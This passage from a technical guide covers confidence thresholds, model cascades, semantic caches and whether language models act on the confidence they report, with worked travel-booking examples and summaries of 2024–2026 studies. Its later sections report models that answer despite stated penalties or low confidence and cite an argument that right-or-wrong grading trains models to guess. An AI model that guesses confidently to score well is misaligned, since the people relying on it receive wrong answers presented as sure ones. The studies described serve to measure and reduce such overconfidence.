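With P(True), a threshold that catches 60% of wrong answers on maths problems might catch anywhere from about 35% to 85% on trivia. Stated confidence missed its target badly even on similar questions, perhaps because models tend to repeat a few round numbers, leaving few usable thresholds. Semantic entropy was one of only three scores whose average gap from the target stayed below 10 points in every test. The pattern was less regular for GPT-4o-mini, where some thresholds set on other data worked slightly better than those set on TriviaQA.

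AUROC does not reveal this problem, because a score can rank right answers above wrong ones equally well on two sets of questions but be higher overall on one of them, so that the same threshold catches a different share of errors. The questions were short and the models were from 2024. An agent's data can change in more ways, for instance when someone adds a tool or replaces the model. Thresholds on the similarity of two texts call for the same caution.

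Chow's paper suggests an easy check. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the designer can use them to predict the error rate without any labels. Suppose the travel program acts on 1,000 requests with an average confidence of 0.96. It should get about 40 of them wrong, or about 4 in a random sample of 100. If a person checks such a sample and finds 15 mistakes, the scores are no longer accurate and the designer needs to set the threshold again.

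## Cascades from word matching to embeddings to model calls

A travel program that samples ten answers to score its confidence makes ten model calls before it does anything for the customer. Many requests don't need any. If a customer types "baggage allowance", the program can find the phrase in a table in a fraction of a millisecond. A cascade runs the checks that need the least computation first, and each check passes on only the requests it can't settle.

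### One request through three stages

Suppose the travel program handles 60 kinds of request, such as changing a flight or claiming a refund, and stores a few dozen phrasings of each. When a customer writes "Could you shift my Friday flight to the morning, pls?", the program first has to work out which kind of request this is, if any.

The first stage normalises the text by converting it to lower case, stripping punctuation and extra spaces, and expanding abbreviations such as "pls". It finds no exact match among the stored phrasings, so it tries keyword rules. The rule for flight changes requires the word "change", but the customer wrote "shift", so this fails too. Keyword rules can also match the wrong messages, since "please don't cancel my flight" contains "cancel my flight". A designer should use them only for phrases that rarely mean anything else.

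The second stage computes an embedding of the message and compares it with the embeddings of the stored phrasings. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two lists and adds up the products, and |a| is the length of a as a vector. The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, though real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.

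The closest stored phrasing is "change my flight to an earlier time", with a similarity of 0.86. The program accepts a match at 0.92 or above, and below 0.60 it rules out all known requests. Since 0.86 falls between the two thresholds, the third stage calls a language model, which reads the message and the three closest kinds of request and picks "change a flight".

```
function identify(message):
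    text = normalise(message)
    if text is a stored phrasing:
        return its request type
    if exactly one keyword rule matches text:
        return that rule's request type

    best, similarity = closest stored phrasing to embed(text)
    if similarity >= UPPER:              # for example 0.92
        return request type of best
    if similarity < LOWER:               # for example 0.60
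        return NONE
    return ask_model(message, three closest request types, NONE)
```

The cascade has now identified only the kind of request. Even a similarity of 0.99 would not show whether she means the flight to Boston or the one to Denver.

### Errors that never reach the model

The table follows 1,000 invented requests through these stages.

| Stage | Requests settled | Error rate | Errors |
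|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| Embeddings | 350 | 8% | 28 |
| Language model | 250 | 5% | 12.5 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.45% | 44.5 |

The program makes 250 model calls instead of 1,000. If a model call costs 1 cent, an embedding costs 0.01 cents and a word check is free, the total cost falls from $10.00 to $2.56.

But 28 of the roughly 45 errors come from the middle stage. These errors are silent because the wrong matches all passed the upper threshold, so they were never sent to the model for correction. Even a perfect model at the last stage would remove only 12 or 13 errors.

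The model's 5% error rate is for the hardest requests, so the cascade's lower overall rate of 4.45% doesn't show that the cascade is more accurate than the model alone. On the 350 requests that the embeddings settled, the model might have made errors in only 2%, or 7 errors instead of the embeddings' 28. The middle stage would then save $3.44 and add 21 errors, so it saves money overall only if an error costs less than about 16 cents. An error may cost that little on a question about baggage, but not on a change to a paid booking.

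Raising the upper threshold is often better than dropping the stage. Suppose a higher threshold sends another 100 requests to the model, including 18 of the 28 errors, and the model gets 5 of the 100 wrong. The total falls by 13 errors for an extra dollar, or about 8 cents per error. To learn whether a real system has such errors, the designer has to check matches the middle stage accepted, for example by sending a random 5% of them to the model.

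*Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) proves a limit on how many cases a fast first stage can wrongly keep. If the stage keeps every case with an estimated risk of θ or less, and the estimates are always within ε of the true risk, the wrongly kept cases make up at most θ + ε of all cases. With θ = 0.05 and ε = 0.03, that is 8%. Here ε is the largest calibration gap at any score, so the usual average, expected calibration error (ECE), is not enough. The bound also requires a probability, which a cosine similarity is not, so the designer first has to use labelled matches to estimate how often matches at a similarity of, for example, 0.92 are wrong.

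### Intent detection

Chatbot developers call this first job intent detection. Many use a small trained classifier instead of a list of phrasings, and a cascade can pass the classifier's doubtful cases to a language model.

Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, tested an early version on six sets of real customer messages. Their classifier took 0.03 seconds per message, while Claude 3 Haiku, a fast language model of the time, took about 1.7. The classifier was less accurate, averaging 0.66 against Haiku's 0.74 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed matches. They measured the classifier's uncertainty by running it up to 20 times on each message, switching off a random tenth of its internal values each time. If the predictions varied too much, they sent the message to the language model.

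On the five sets where the training and test messages came from the same source, the cascade scored 0.74, against 0.76 for the language model alone. Over all six sets, it took a little more than half as long as the language model. The sixth set came from a question forum that the training messages did not cover, and there the classifier scored 0.46, the language model 0.62 and the cascade only 0.49. The cascade therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the classifier and the language model on familiar kinds of message, but only a sixth of it on the unfamiliar kind. The classifier's predictions on the forum messages were evidently often wrong but stable, so the software did not pass those messages to the language model.

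The later paper *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty by how unfamiliar a message is. The software tries to rebuild the message's embedding from those of training messages, and a large error suggests that the training data contained nothing similar. Such messages go to Llama 3.1-8B, a small open language model, along with descriptions of the classifier's three most likely intents. The model picks one or labels the message out of scope, meaning that it matches no supported request. The model cannot choose the right intent if the classifier left it out of its top three.

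The threshold determined how many of the classifier's errors the model had a chance to fix. On messages to a seller of fitness supplements, the threshold that sent the fewest messages to the model passed on only 40% of the supported requests that the classifier had got wrong, while the one that sent the most passed on 88%. Sending more messages to the model usually helped. Average F1 on three public datasets rose from 0.722 to 0.761 as the threshold let more through, but slipped to 0.757 when the model handled every message.

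A cascade only makes sense if the later stage is better at the cases it receives. Zaera and colleagues first trained Llama on a few examples of each intent. Without that training, F1 on their own company's booking requests fell from 0.831 when the model was used sparingly to 0.748 when it handled every message. Designers therefore have to compare the two stages on the same doubtful requests before assuming the more expensive one should decide.

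### Semantic caches

A semantic cache stores past questions with the model's answers. When a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the cache returns the old answer and skips the model call. For example, "Can my dog eat honey" and "what's the deal with dogs and honey" can share an answer. The cache uses the embedding comparison from the middle stage of the cascade but returns an answer directly, so a bad match immediately gives the user a wrong answer. Later users with similar questions may get it too, which also makes caches a target for attackers who plant false answers.

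In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) replayed 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 web searches through a cache with a fixed threshold. The error rates in the table are shares of all requests, including those sent to the model.

| Threshold | Chat: reused | Chat: wrong | Searches: reused | Searches: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
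| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

At the loosest threshold, 40% of the reused answers to searches counted as wrong. Even at 0.99, the share was about one in eight.

These figures are too high, as Xin and Abouelseoud found when one of them checked a sample by hand. The labels count reuse as an error whenever two questions belong to different groups in the dataset, and the dataset put "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card" in different groups. They estimate that more than 80% of the supposed errors above 0.97 were harmless. Between 0.80 and 0.97, 12% of the supposed errors in chat and 40% of those in searches were harmless, while a few matches labelled correct were wrong. Applying these shares, which come from small samples, to the top row would lower its error rates to roughly 7% for chat and 22% for searches.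 A cache with a loose threshold would still answer about one search in five wrongly.

### Learning a threshold for each stored question

A single threshold does not suit every question. A loose paraphrase of "what is the capital of France" is probably safe to match, but changing one word in "what is the change fee on a basic fare" can change the answer. *vCache* (Schroeder et al.) therefore learns a separate threshold for each stored question and lets the operator set a limit δ on the error rate.

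Whenever the cache calls the model, it compares the new answer with the stored one, and records how similar the two questions were and whether the stored answer would have been right. Once a stored question has enough of these records, the software fits an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of a correct reuse at each similarity. It then takes a cautious estimate, α, from the curve.

The cache then decides partly at random. If it calls the model with probability τ, the chance of serving a wrong answer is at most (1 − τ)(1 − α). To keep this within δ, it sets

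τ = 1 − δ / (1 − α)

or zero if the result is negative. With a limit of 1%, it always reuses the stored answer if α is at least 0.99, reuses it 20% of the time if α is 0.95, and 10% of the time if α is 0.90. The remaining requests go to the model, and each of them adds another record.

Schroeder et al. report that vCache reused up to 12.5 times as many answers and made up to 26 times fewer errors than caches with fixed thresholds or specially trained embeddings. In a separate test on chat prompts with a 1% error limit, Xin and Abouelseoud measured an error rate of only 0.02%, but vCache answered just 1.2% of requests from its cache. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, found that it answered 16.4% on a similar set of prompts with the same limit. The difference may come from how the two tests filled the cache. Xin and Abouelseoud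 stored every request as a new entry, which spread the records thinly over many near-copies.

Both studies attribute the low reuse to the same rule, which requires an entry to have at least four records of its own before it can be used to answer a request. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, the closest match had fewer than four records for 33% to 64% of requests.

The limit also applies only to disagreement with the model, so a reused answer that repeats the model's mistake counts as correct. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache built on vCache's method with live models that answered 8% to 38% of queries correctly, and 62% to 92% of the reused answers were wrong. An agent that caches its own unchecked answers can repeat one hallucination across many queries.

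### Spending an error budget across requests

vCache applies its limit to every request separately. Suppose the limit is 1%, and among 100 requests 80 carry a 0.2% risk of a wrong reuse and 20 carry a 3% risk. vCache would reuse an answer for all of the first group but for only a third of the second, about 87 in total. If the cache answered all 100, the expected number of errors would be 80 × 0.002 + 20 × 0.03 = 0.76, which is still below one in a hundred.

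Cui and colleagues built a cache called Surplus around this idea. It groups paraphrases into clusters that share records, so a new phrasing can benefit from the records of older ones. It then sorts requests into 48 bins by estimated risk and allows reuse in as many bins as the error budget permits, starting with the safest. The risk estimates only need to rank requests correctly, because the cache measures the actual error rate in each bin.

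To measure its errors, the cache uses the result of every model call to check the request's bin, which requires no extra calls. It also audits a small random share of the requests it would otherwise answer from storage. If it audits 5% of them and finds 3 bad matches, it estimates that it has served 3 × 0.95/0.05 = 57 wrong answers. This estimate is right on average whatever order the requests arrive in. If the estimated errors exceed the error budget, the cache closes bins until they are back within it.

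Cui and colleagues compared Surplus with vCache on five streams of queries. The table shows the share of requests answered from the cache with an error limit of 1%.

| Stream | vCache | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 16.4% | 25.5% |
| Classification prompts, random order | 17.4% | 25.5% |
| Web searches | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Classification prompts, sorted by class | 38.9% | 36.4% |
| Mixed datasets | 7.6% | 9.5% |

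With error limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations and vCache in 14. A fixed threshold set by a conformal method on the first 10% of each stream was much less reliable. When the classification prompts arrived sorted by class, its final error rate was more than 11 times the 1% limit, because the early requests did not resemble the later ones.

The savings depend heavily on the kind of traffic. For web searches, Surplus still sent 93% of requests to the model at the 1% limit, partly because 30% of the searches had no paraphrase in the stream. Like vCache, Surplus relies on its feedback. Human reviewers were stricter about reused search answers than the benchmark's labels, so an operator who needs a true 1% error rate would need stricter feedback or a lower limit.

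### Checking borderline matches

A designer can keep two fixed thresholds, instead of learning better ones, and have a second model check the matches that fall between them. Checking before the user gets an answer adds a delay. Krites, from *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), avoids the delay by checking in the background. The user gets a newly generated answer, and if the second model approves the borderline match, the cache can use it next time.

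Xin and Abouelseoud measured the effect of checking first. Their cache accepted matches at 0.97 or above and rejected those below a lower threshold, which they varied from 0.80 to 0.95. A small model read the new question and the stored answer to decide whether to accept matches in between. Each check took about 33 milliseconds, or 9 to 19 milliseconds averaged over all requests, which is very little time compared with a call to a large model.

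A perfect checker would have let the cache answer up to 21 percentage points more of the chat prompts and 28 points more of the searches at the same error rate. An off-the-shelf relevance model gained only 0.9 to 3.1 points on chat. On searches, it did worse than a fixed threshold at five of six settings and tied at the other. When the researchers ranked borderline searches by plain similarity, reuse was correct for 73% of the top 5%, compared with 68% when they ranked them by the relevance model's score.

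Training the same checker on borderline cases from each dataset raised its AUROC on later borderline cases from 0.72 to 0.88 for chat and from 0.60 to 0.71 for searches. After this training, it beat a fixed threshold at all 18 settings on three datasets, by up to 6.9 points. Larger models without this training did not help. A checker therefore has to be good at the cases that the earlier stages leave unresolved, and a high score on easier matches is little evidence that it is.

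Training can also make the checker worse. In messages to Comcast's customer support, the share of borderline matches that the cache could safely reuse rose from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% later. The checker's AUROC fell from 0.86 before training to 0.68 after. A simple statistical test on the share of correct matches detected the shift, so a designer who keeps collecting labels can tell when the checker is out of date.

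### Why a similarity threshold does not carry over to another model

What a cosine similarity of 0.80 means depends on the embedding model. Some models place all texts in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated sentences get high similarity scores. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu, 2026) compared two widely used models on chat prompts, Quora questions and written instructions.

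| | MiniLM | gte-base |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of two random queries | About 0 | 0.69 to 0.76 |
| Median similarity to the closest other query | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Share of requests answered from the cache at a threshold of 0.55 | Up to 99% | 100% |

With gte-base, two random queries have a similarity above the 0.55 threshold, so every request matched something. A team that switched from MiniLM to gte-base and kept its threshold would see a 100% reuse rate while the cache returned unrelated answers.

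Kulkarni and colleagues then moved the gte-base threshold to 0.85, which is at the same position in its distribution as 0.55 is in MiniLM's. This made the cache usable for their experiment, but the results still differed between the two models. With otherwise identical settings, the cache answered 57% of chat prompts with MiniLM and 76% with gte-base, while for Quora questions it answered 60% with MiniLM and 55% with gte-base.

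Matching the positions also does not make the reused answers correct. The researchers had picked 0.55 to compare ways of clearing out old entries, not as a safe threshold. A small language model judged samples of the MiniLM matches and found that only 2.1% to 3.9% of those for chat prompts and Quora questions could reuse the stored answer. Nobody checked these judgments by hand, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a threshold can clearly produce many matches without producing many good ones. After changing the embedding model, the designer has to label a new sample of matches and use it to set the threshold.

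### Near-identical sentences that need different answers

Raising the threshold does not remove every bad match, because some of the worst matches also have some of the highest similarity scores. "Move my Friday flight to the morning" and "move my Friday flight to the evening" differ by only one word. An embedding represents the whole sentence, so changing that word may shift it very little, even though the change reverses what the customer wants. Xin and Abouelseoud give another example, "how do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription". In their Quora data, the same problem arises with George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush.

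Long prompts built from a template make this worse. Kulkarni and colleagues found chat prompts that differed only in the text to process but had almost identical embeddings, because the long opening instruction they shared outweighed the rest. Even among the closest tenth of chat matches, the judge approved reuse in only 8.9%. Agents are especially prone to this problem because their software often wraps every request in the same instructions, so an agent's cache should compare only the part of the prompt that varies.

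Xin and Abouelseoud tested a proposed fix that forbids a match if the two sentences have different main verbs. It separated "pause" from "cancel", but not "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio". After the rule removed the easy cases, the checker was worse at judging the rest, and its AUROC on chat prompts fell from 0.86 to 0.77. Comparing the verb together with its object might work better, but they did not test that. A sensible precaution for the travel program is to extract dates, times, cities and booking numbers from both requests and reject the match if any differ.

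Even identical sentences can need different answers. Two customers who ask "when does my flight leave?" have different bookings, and the answer to "what is the change fee?" may be out of date by next week. Exact word matching can't detect either problem, so these cases would probably account for some of the 1% of errors at the first stage. The program can safely use the stored phrasing to identify the request, but it should do a new lookup for any answer that depends on who is asking or when.

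The same goes for replies such as "the second one", whose meaning depends on the conversation. Xin and Abouelseoud cite Atalar and colleagues' 2026 study of caches for longer conversations, in which embedding distance ranked good reuses above bad ones with an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.74. A model trained on past judgements of reuse reached 0.75 to 0.89.

### From small models to large ones

The last stage can be a cascade too, with a small model answering first and a large one taking over when needed. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) describes the basic form with two models. If the software rejects a share r of the small model's answers, the average cost per question is

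cost = small model + decision + r × large model

Suppose a call to the small model costs 1 unit, deciding whether to accept its answer costs 1, and a call to the large model costs 20. If the software rejects 30% of the small model's answers and sends those queries to the large model, the average cost per query is 1 + 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 8, compared with 20 for the large model alone. The cascade is cheaper if the software rejects fewer than 90% of the answers. Its accuracy depends on how well the software chooses which answers to reject.

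Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025), in *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, base that choice on agreement in meaning. Semantic entropy compares several answers from one model, while their method compares one answer from each of several small models. The software measures the similarity of every pair of answers and gives each answer its average similarity to the others. The best average is the confidence score:

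score = max over i of the average similarity between answer i and the other answers

Suppose three models explain an airline's refund policy. Answers A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C of 0.4, and B and C of 0.5. The average similarity to the other two answers is 0.65 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.45 for C, so the score is the highest average, 0.70. The customer gets answer B if the threshold is 0.6, but the large model answers instead if it is 0.8.

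Soiffer and colleagues tested this with small models of up to 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.1-70B as the large model. The cascades in the table used 40% of the large model's computation. The alternative cascade relied on one small model's token probabilities.

| Task | Agreement | Token probabilities | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given passage (accuracy) | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
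| News summaries (word overlap with a reference) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French to English translation (quality score) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia from memory (accuracy) | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |

On the passage questions, the cascade beat the large model, partly because choosing the answer with the most support itself improves accuracy. It also reached nearly the large model's quality in 40% of the time, with the small models running in parallel. Much of that time saving would disappear if they ran one after another.

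A weak model can be useful in such a group. In one translation test, Soiffer and colleagues used a much worse model only to check the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times its size. Disagreement between the two was a better signal for calling a still larger model than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's own token probabilities.

The method worked poorly on trivia, where answers were one to three tokens long and only one of the small models knew enough to answer well. The weaker models disagreed with that model so often that their disagreement was little help in judging whether it was right. Agreement can also mislead if all the models learned the same outdated fee.

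Soiffer and colleagues expect the method to fail for computer code, where two similar programs can behave differently. An agent's tool calls have the same problem, since change_flight(booking="BOS417") and change_flight(booking="DEN417") are almost the same text but change different bookings. The software should therefore check whether the tool and its arguments match exactly, as Ye and colleagues did when they grouped sampled calls.

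Some questions are too hard for every model in the cascade, and passing them upwards only adds cost. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) lets the small models decline such questions. Compared with cascades in which only the last model could decline, this raised the abstention rate by 4.1% on average, cut costs by 13.0% and reduced errors by 5.0%. For the travel program, declining early could also give the customer more time to call the airline before her flight.

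*CascadeDebate* (Chang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds a discussion before each handover. When a model is unsure, a small group of agents of the same size discusses the question, and only unresolved cases go to a larger model and finally to a human expert. On five benchmarks in science, medicine and general knowledge, this beat ordinary cascades and stand-alone groups of agents by up to 27%. Adjusting the thresholds during use raised accuracy by 21% to 52% relative to fixed thresholds.

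## Whether models act on the confidence they report

In a cascade, the surrounding code compares each score with a threshold to determine what happens next. Many agents have no such code. Instead, the designer instructs the model to ask or stop when it is unsure and trusts it to comply. The travel program might be instructed to change a paid booking only if it is at least 90% sure. If the model reports 60% confidence and changes the booking anyway, no code blocks the change.

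Trusting the model takes less work than writing the code, but it is safe only if the model acts on the confidence it reports. Three studies from 2026 tested whether models do this, and their results seem to conflict.

### Raising the penalty for wrong answers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models a scoring rule in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. By Chow's rule, a model should answer only if its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 91% for 10, and 99% for 100. The prompt stated the penalty but not the threshold.

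The questions came from school mathematics, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and Humanity's Last Exam. Raising the penalty as far as 100 hardly changed the models' stated confidence, and they still answered nearly every question. Instructing the models in another version of the prompt to abstain if their confidence was too low made no real difference either.

The researchers then applied the threshold themselves to each model's stated confidence. The table shows scores for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties (λ) of 10 or more. The scores are divided by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties. On this scale, a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the threshold, and one that always abstains scores 0.

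| Model | Average stated confidence | Choices that fit the stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, outside rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

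The outside rule raised the score of all ten models, but none reached 0, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The stated confidences were far too high, so many wrong answers passed even a strict threshold, and enforcing the threshold in code can't correct that overconfidence. On the graduate-level science questions, where most of the models were better calibrated, the outside rule raised scores by between 0.02 and 0.16 across all penalties.

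Both versions of the prompt also told the model to provide its "best answer", which may have contributed to the result because a model could interpret that as an instruction to answer every time.

### Changing a model's confidence from inside

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o first answered all of them and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence as the calibrated token probability of the option it chose.

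GPT-4o was then given the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some might have no correct answer (though all of them had one). It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly. Its earlier confidence best predicted whether it would abstain, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty or wording. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

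GPT-4o tended to abstain when its confidence was low, but this did not separate wrong answers from right ones very well. Wrong answers fell by 229 and right answers by 337. If its other answers stayed the same, about 60% of the answers it withheld were right. Withholding them was worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

To test whether confidence affects how often a model abstains, the researchers used activation steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. The pattern was the difference between Gemma 3 27B's average activity on 25 questions where it was confident and on 25 where it was not. They then added this pattern, or its reverse, on 500 new questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these. The strongest steering towards confidence cut this to 7.0%, and the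 strongest steering away from it raised it to 66.5%.

A weakness of this experiment is that the researchers defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstain option. The pattern may therefore have pushed the model directly towards or away from abstaining. Their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but its measure of that shift also includes the abstain option.

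In the last experiment, the prompt gave an explicit threshold T. It told the model to rate its confidence silently, answer if the rating was above T, and otherwise pick the fifth option, described as asking a better-informed model for advice. Abstentions rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o did not apply it exactly. The researchers' fitted rule gives the threshold at which it abstained half the time, leaving aside a small correction for difficulty:

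T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

A model that followed the prompt's threshold exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold rose above its confidence. GPT-4o switched earlier. At 80% confidence, it was already abstaining half the time when the threshold was 46%, and at 100% confidence when it was 82%. The weight on confidence also differed between models, from 0.66 for Gemma to 1.80 for GPT-4o. If a designer writes "90%" in a prompt, the model may apply quite a different threshold, which may change when the designer switches models.

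The prompt's wording also mattered. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained on only 4% of questions. These choices make sense in a study of how abstention works, but they exclude the models and prompts a designer should worry about, those that produce almost no abstentions.

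### What the stated number measures

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked what a model's stated confidence predicts. Eight models answered questions from up to four benchmarks and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its own answer and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC over 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero.

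The difference alone proves little, because a program that estimates its chance of being right and keeps every answer it rates above 0.7 could produce it. Its ratings would predict its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but would predict correctness only as well as its evidence allows. Kumaran therefore took the four models that answer without reasoning first and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the models' choices (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). This is fairly good evidence that stated confidence reflects something besides an estimate of being right. The test is weaker for models that reason at length, because the probability of their final answer token captures less of their uncertainty.

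The internal activity of Gemma 4 31B gave the same result. A classifier that read this activity just after the answer, before the model had seen the option to abstain, predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran also built a steering pattern from the activity at that point under high and low stated confidence, and removed what it shared with token probabilities. Steering with it still changed how often the model abstained. This pattern came from runs with no abstain option, so it avoids the weakness of the earlier steering experiment.

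If the travel program reports 0.9 for Boston, the number may therefore reflect its readiness to go ahead with Boston more than the chance that Boston is right. A designer who sees the program act whenever its number is high can conclude that its actions match its reported confidence, but not that the confidence is accurate. The models' choices still had some value, because in every combination the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

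### How far the three studies agree

| Study | What the model chose | What the prompt said about abstaining | Confidence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Answer or abstain, with a confidence rating in the same reply | The penalty for a wrong answer | Stated |
| Kumaran and colleagues | One of four options, or a fifth to abstain | A warning, or an explicit threshold | Token probabilities and stated, from an earlier run |
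| Kumaran | Keep or withdraw an answer already given | A user would see the answer | Token probabilities and stated, from an earlier step |

Much of the conflict arises because the studies tested different things. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model abstains more when its confidence is lower, while Wang and colleagues tested whether it abstains more when mistakes have worse consequences. A travel program that abstains only when its confidence is below 0.2, whether a change to a trip costs $5 or $5,000, would pass the first test but fail the second.

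The prompts may explain some of the rest. GPT-4o responded when the prompt gave it a threshold, while the models in the penalty study had to work out the threshold from the penalty. The two studies share no model version, so we can't tell from them whether working out the threshold is the obstacle. Giving the same models the penalty in one prompt and the threshold in another would test this.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that models can detect unanswerable questions but have too high a threshold for abstaining. In ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they compared the score of the likeliest first token of an answer with that of the likeliest first token of a refusal such as "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of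 the unanswerable ones. Components in the models' earlier layers built up a preference for answering, and components in later layers counteracted it, often too weakly to reverse it. A small classifier trained on the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default.

These results favour relying on code outside the model for any action where a mistake would be serious. An instruction in the prompt can still reduce errors, but the designer has to test it with the exact model and wording, at each level of risk the agent will face.

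### Why grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for models' reluctance to abstain. Their argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can't infer them from other facts. The researchers show that if a certain share of these facts appears only once in the text, a well-calibrated model should get at least roughly that share wrong, even if the text contains no errors. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

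Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked work this way. They include SWE-bench, where a coding agent that stops to ask a necessary question gets the same score as one that fails.

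Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second scores higher, 64 to 60, even though it gave 36 wrong answers.

The argument also depends on developers selecting and training models for high scores on such tests. This is a claim about how companies behave, so it can't be proved mathematically. It is plausible, since developers publicise these scores, but the direct test would be to train the same model under two grading rules and compare how often it guesses.

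As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the same rule as in the penalty study, except that here the threshold determines the penalty. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (they print 2, but their formula gives 3) and 9 points for 0.9. With a penalty of 3, the guessing model above would score 64 − 108 = −44, while the other would still score 60. In the later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they call such tests "open rubric" evaluations. They want to add these targets and penalties to existing benchmarks because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards.

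The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* replies that the idea isn't new. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that others had noticed the problem with right-or-wrong grading, and present the need to change the main benchmarks as their own point. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and extends it to reward models, which score answers during training. It adds that using a language model as the grader makes the problem worse.

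The models in the penalty study ignored penalties stated in the prompt, as one would expect if training had taught them always to answer. This result suggests that open-rubric tests would at first only reveal the habit of always answering. To change that habit, developers would have to train models on such scoring or use it to choose between them.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat all errors as equally serious and judge an answer only by the prompt and the response. Their analysis doesn't cover the case where the travel program moves the Boston flight when the customer meant Denver, because that mistake depends on something the prompt doesn't contain.

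### How much current models differ

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. In the spring of 2026, according to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy recorded on the test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got 57 right, answered about 37 wrongly and declined about 6. The hallucination rate is easy to confuse with the share of all the model's answers that were wrong, which was about 39%.

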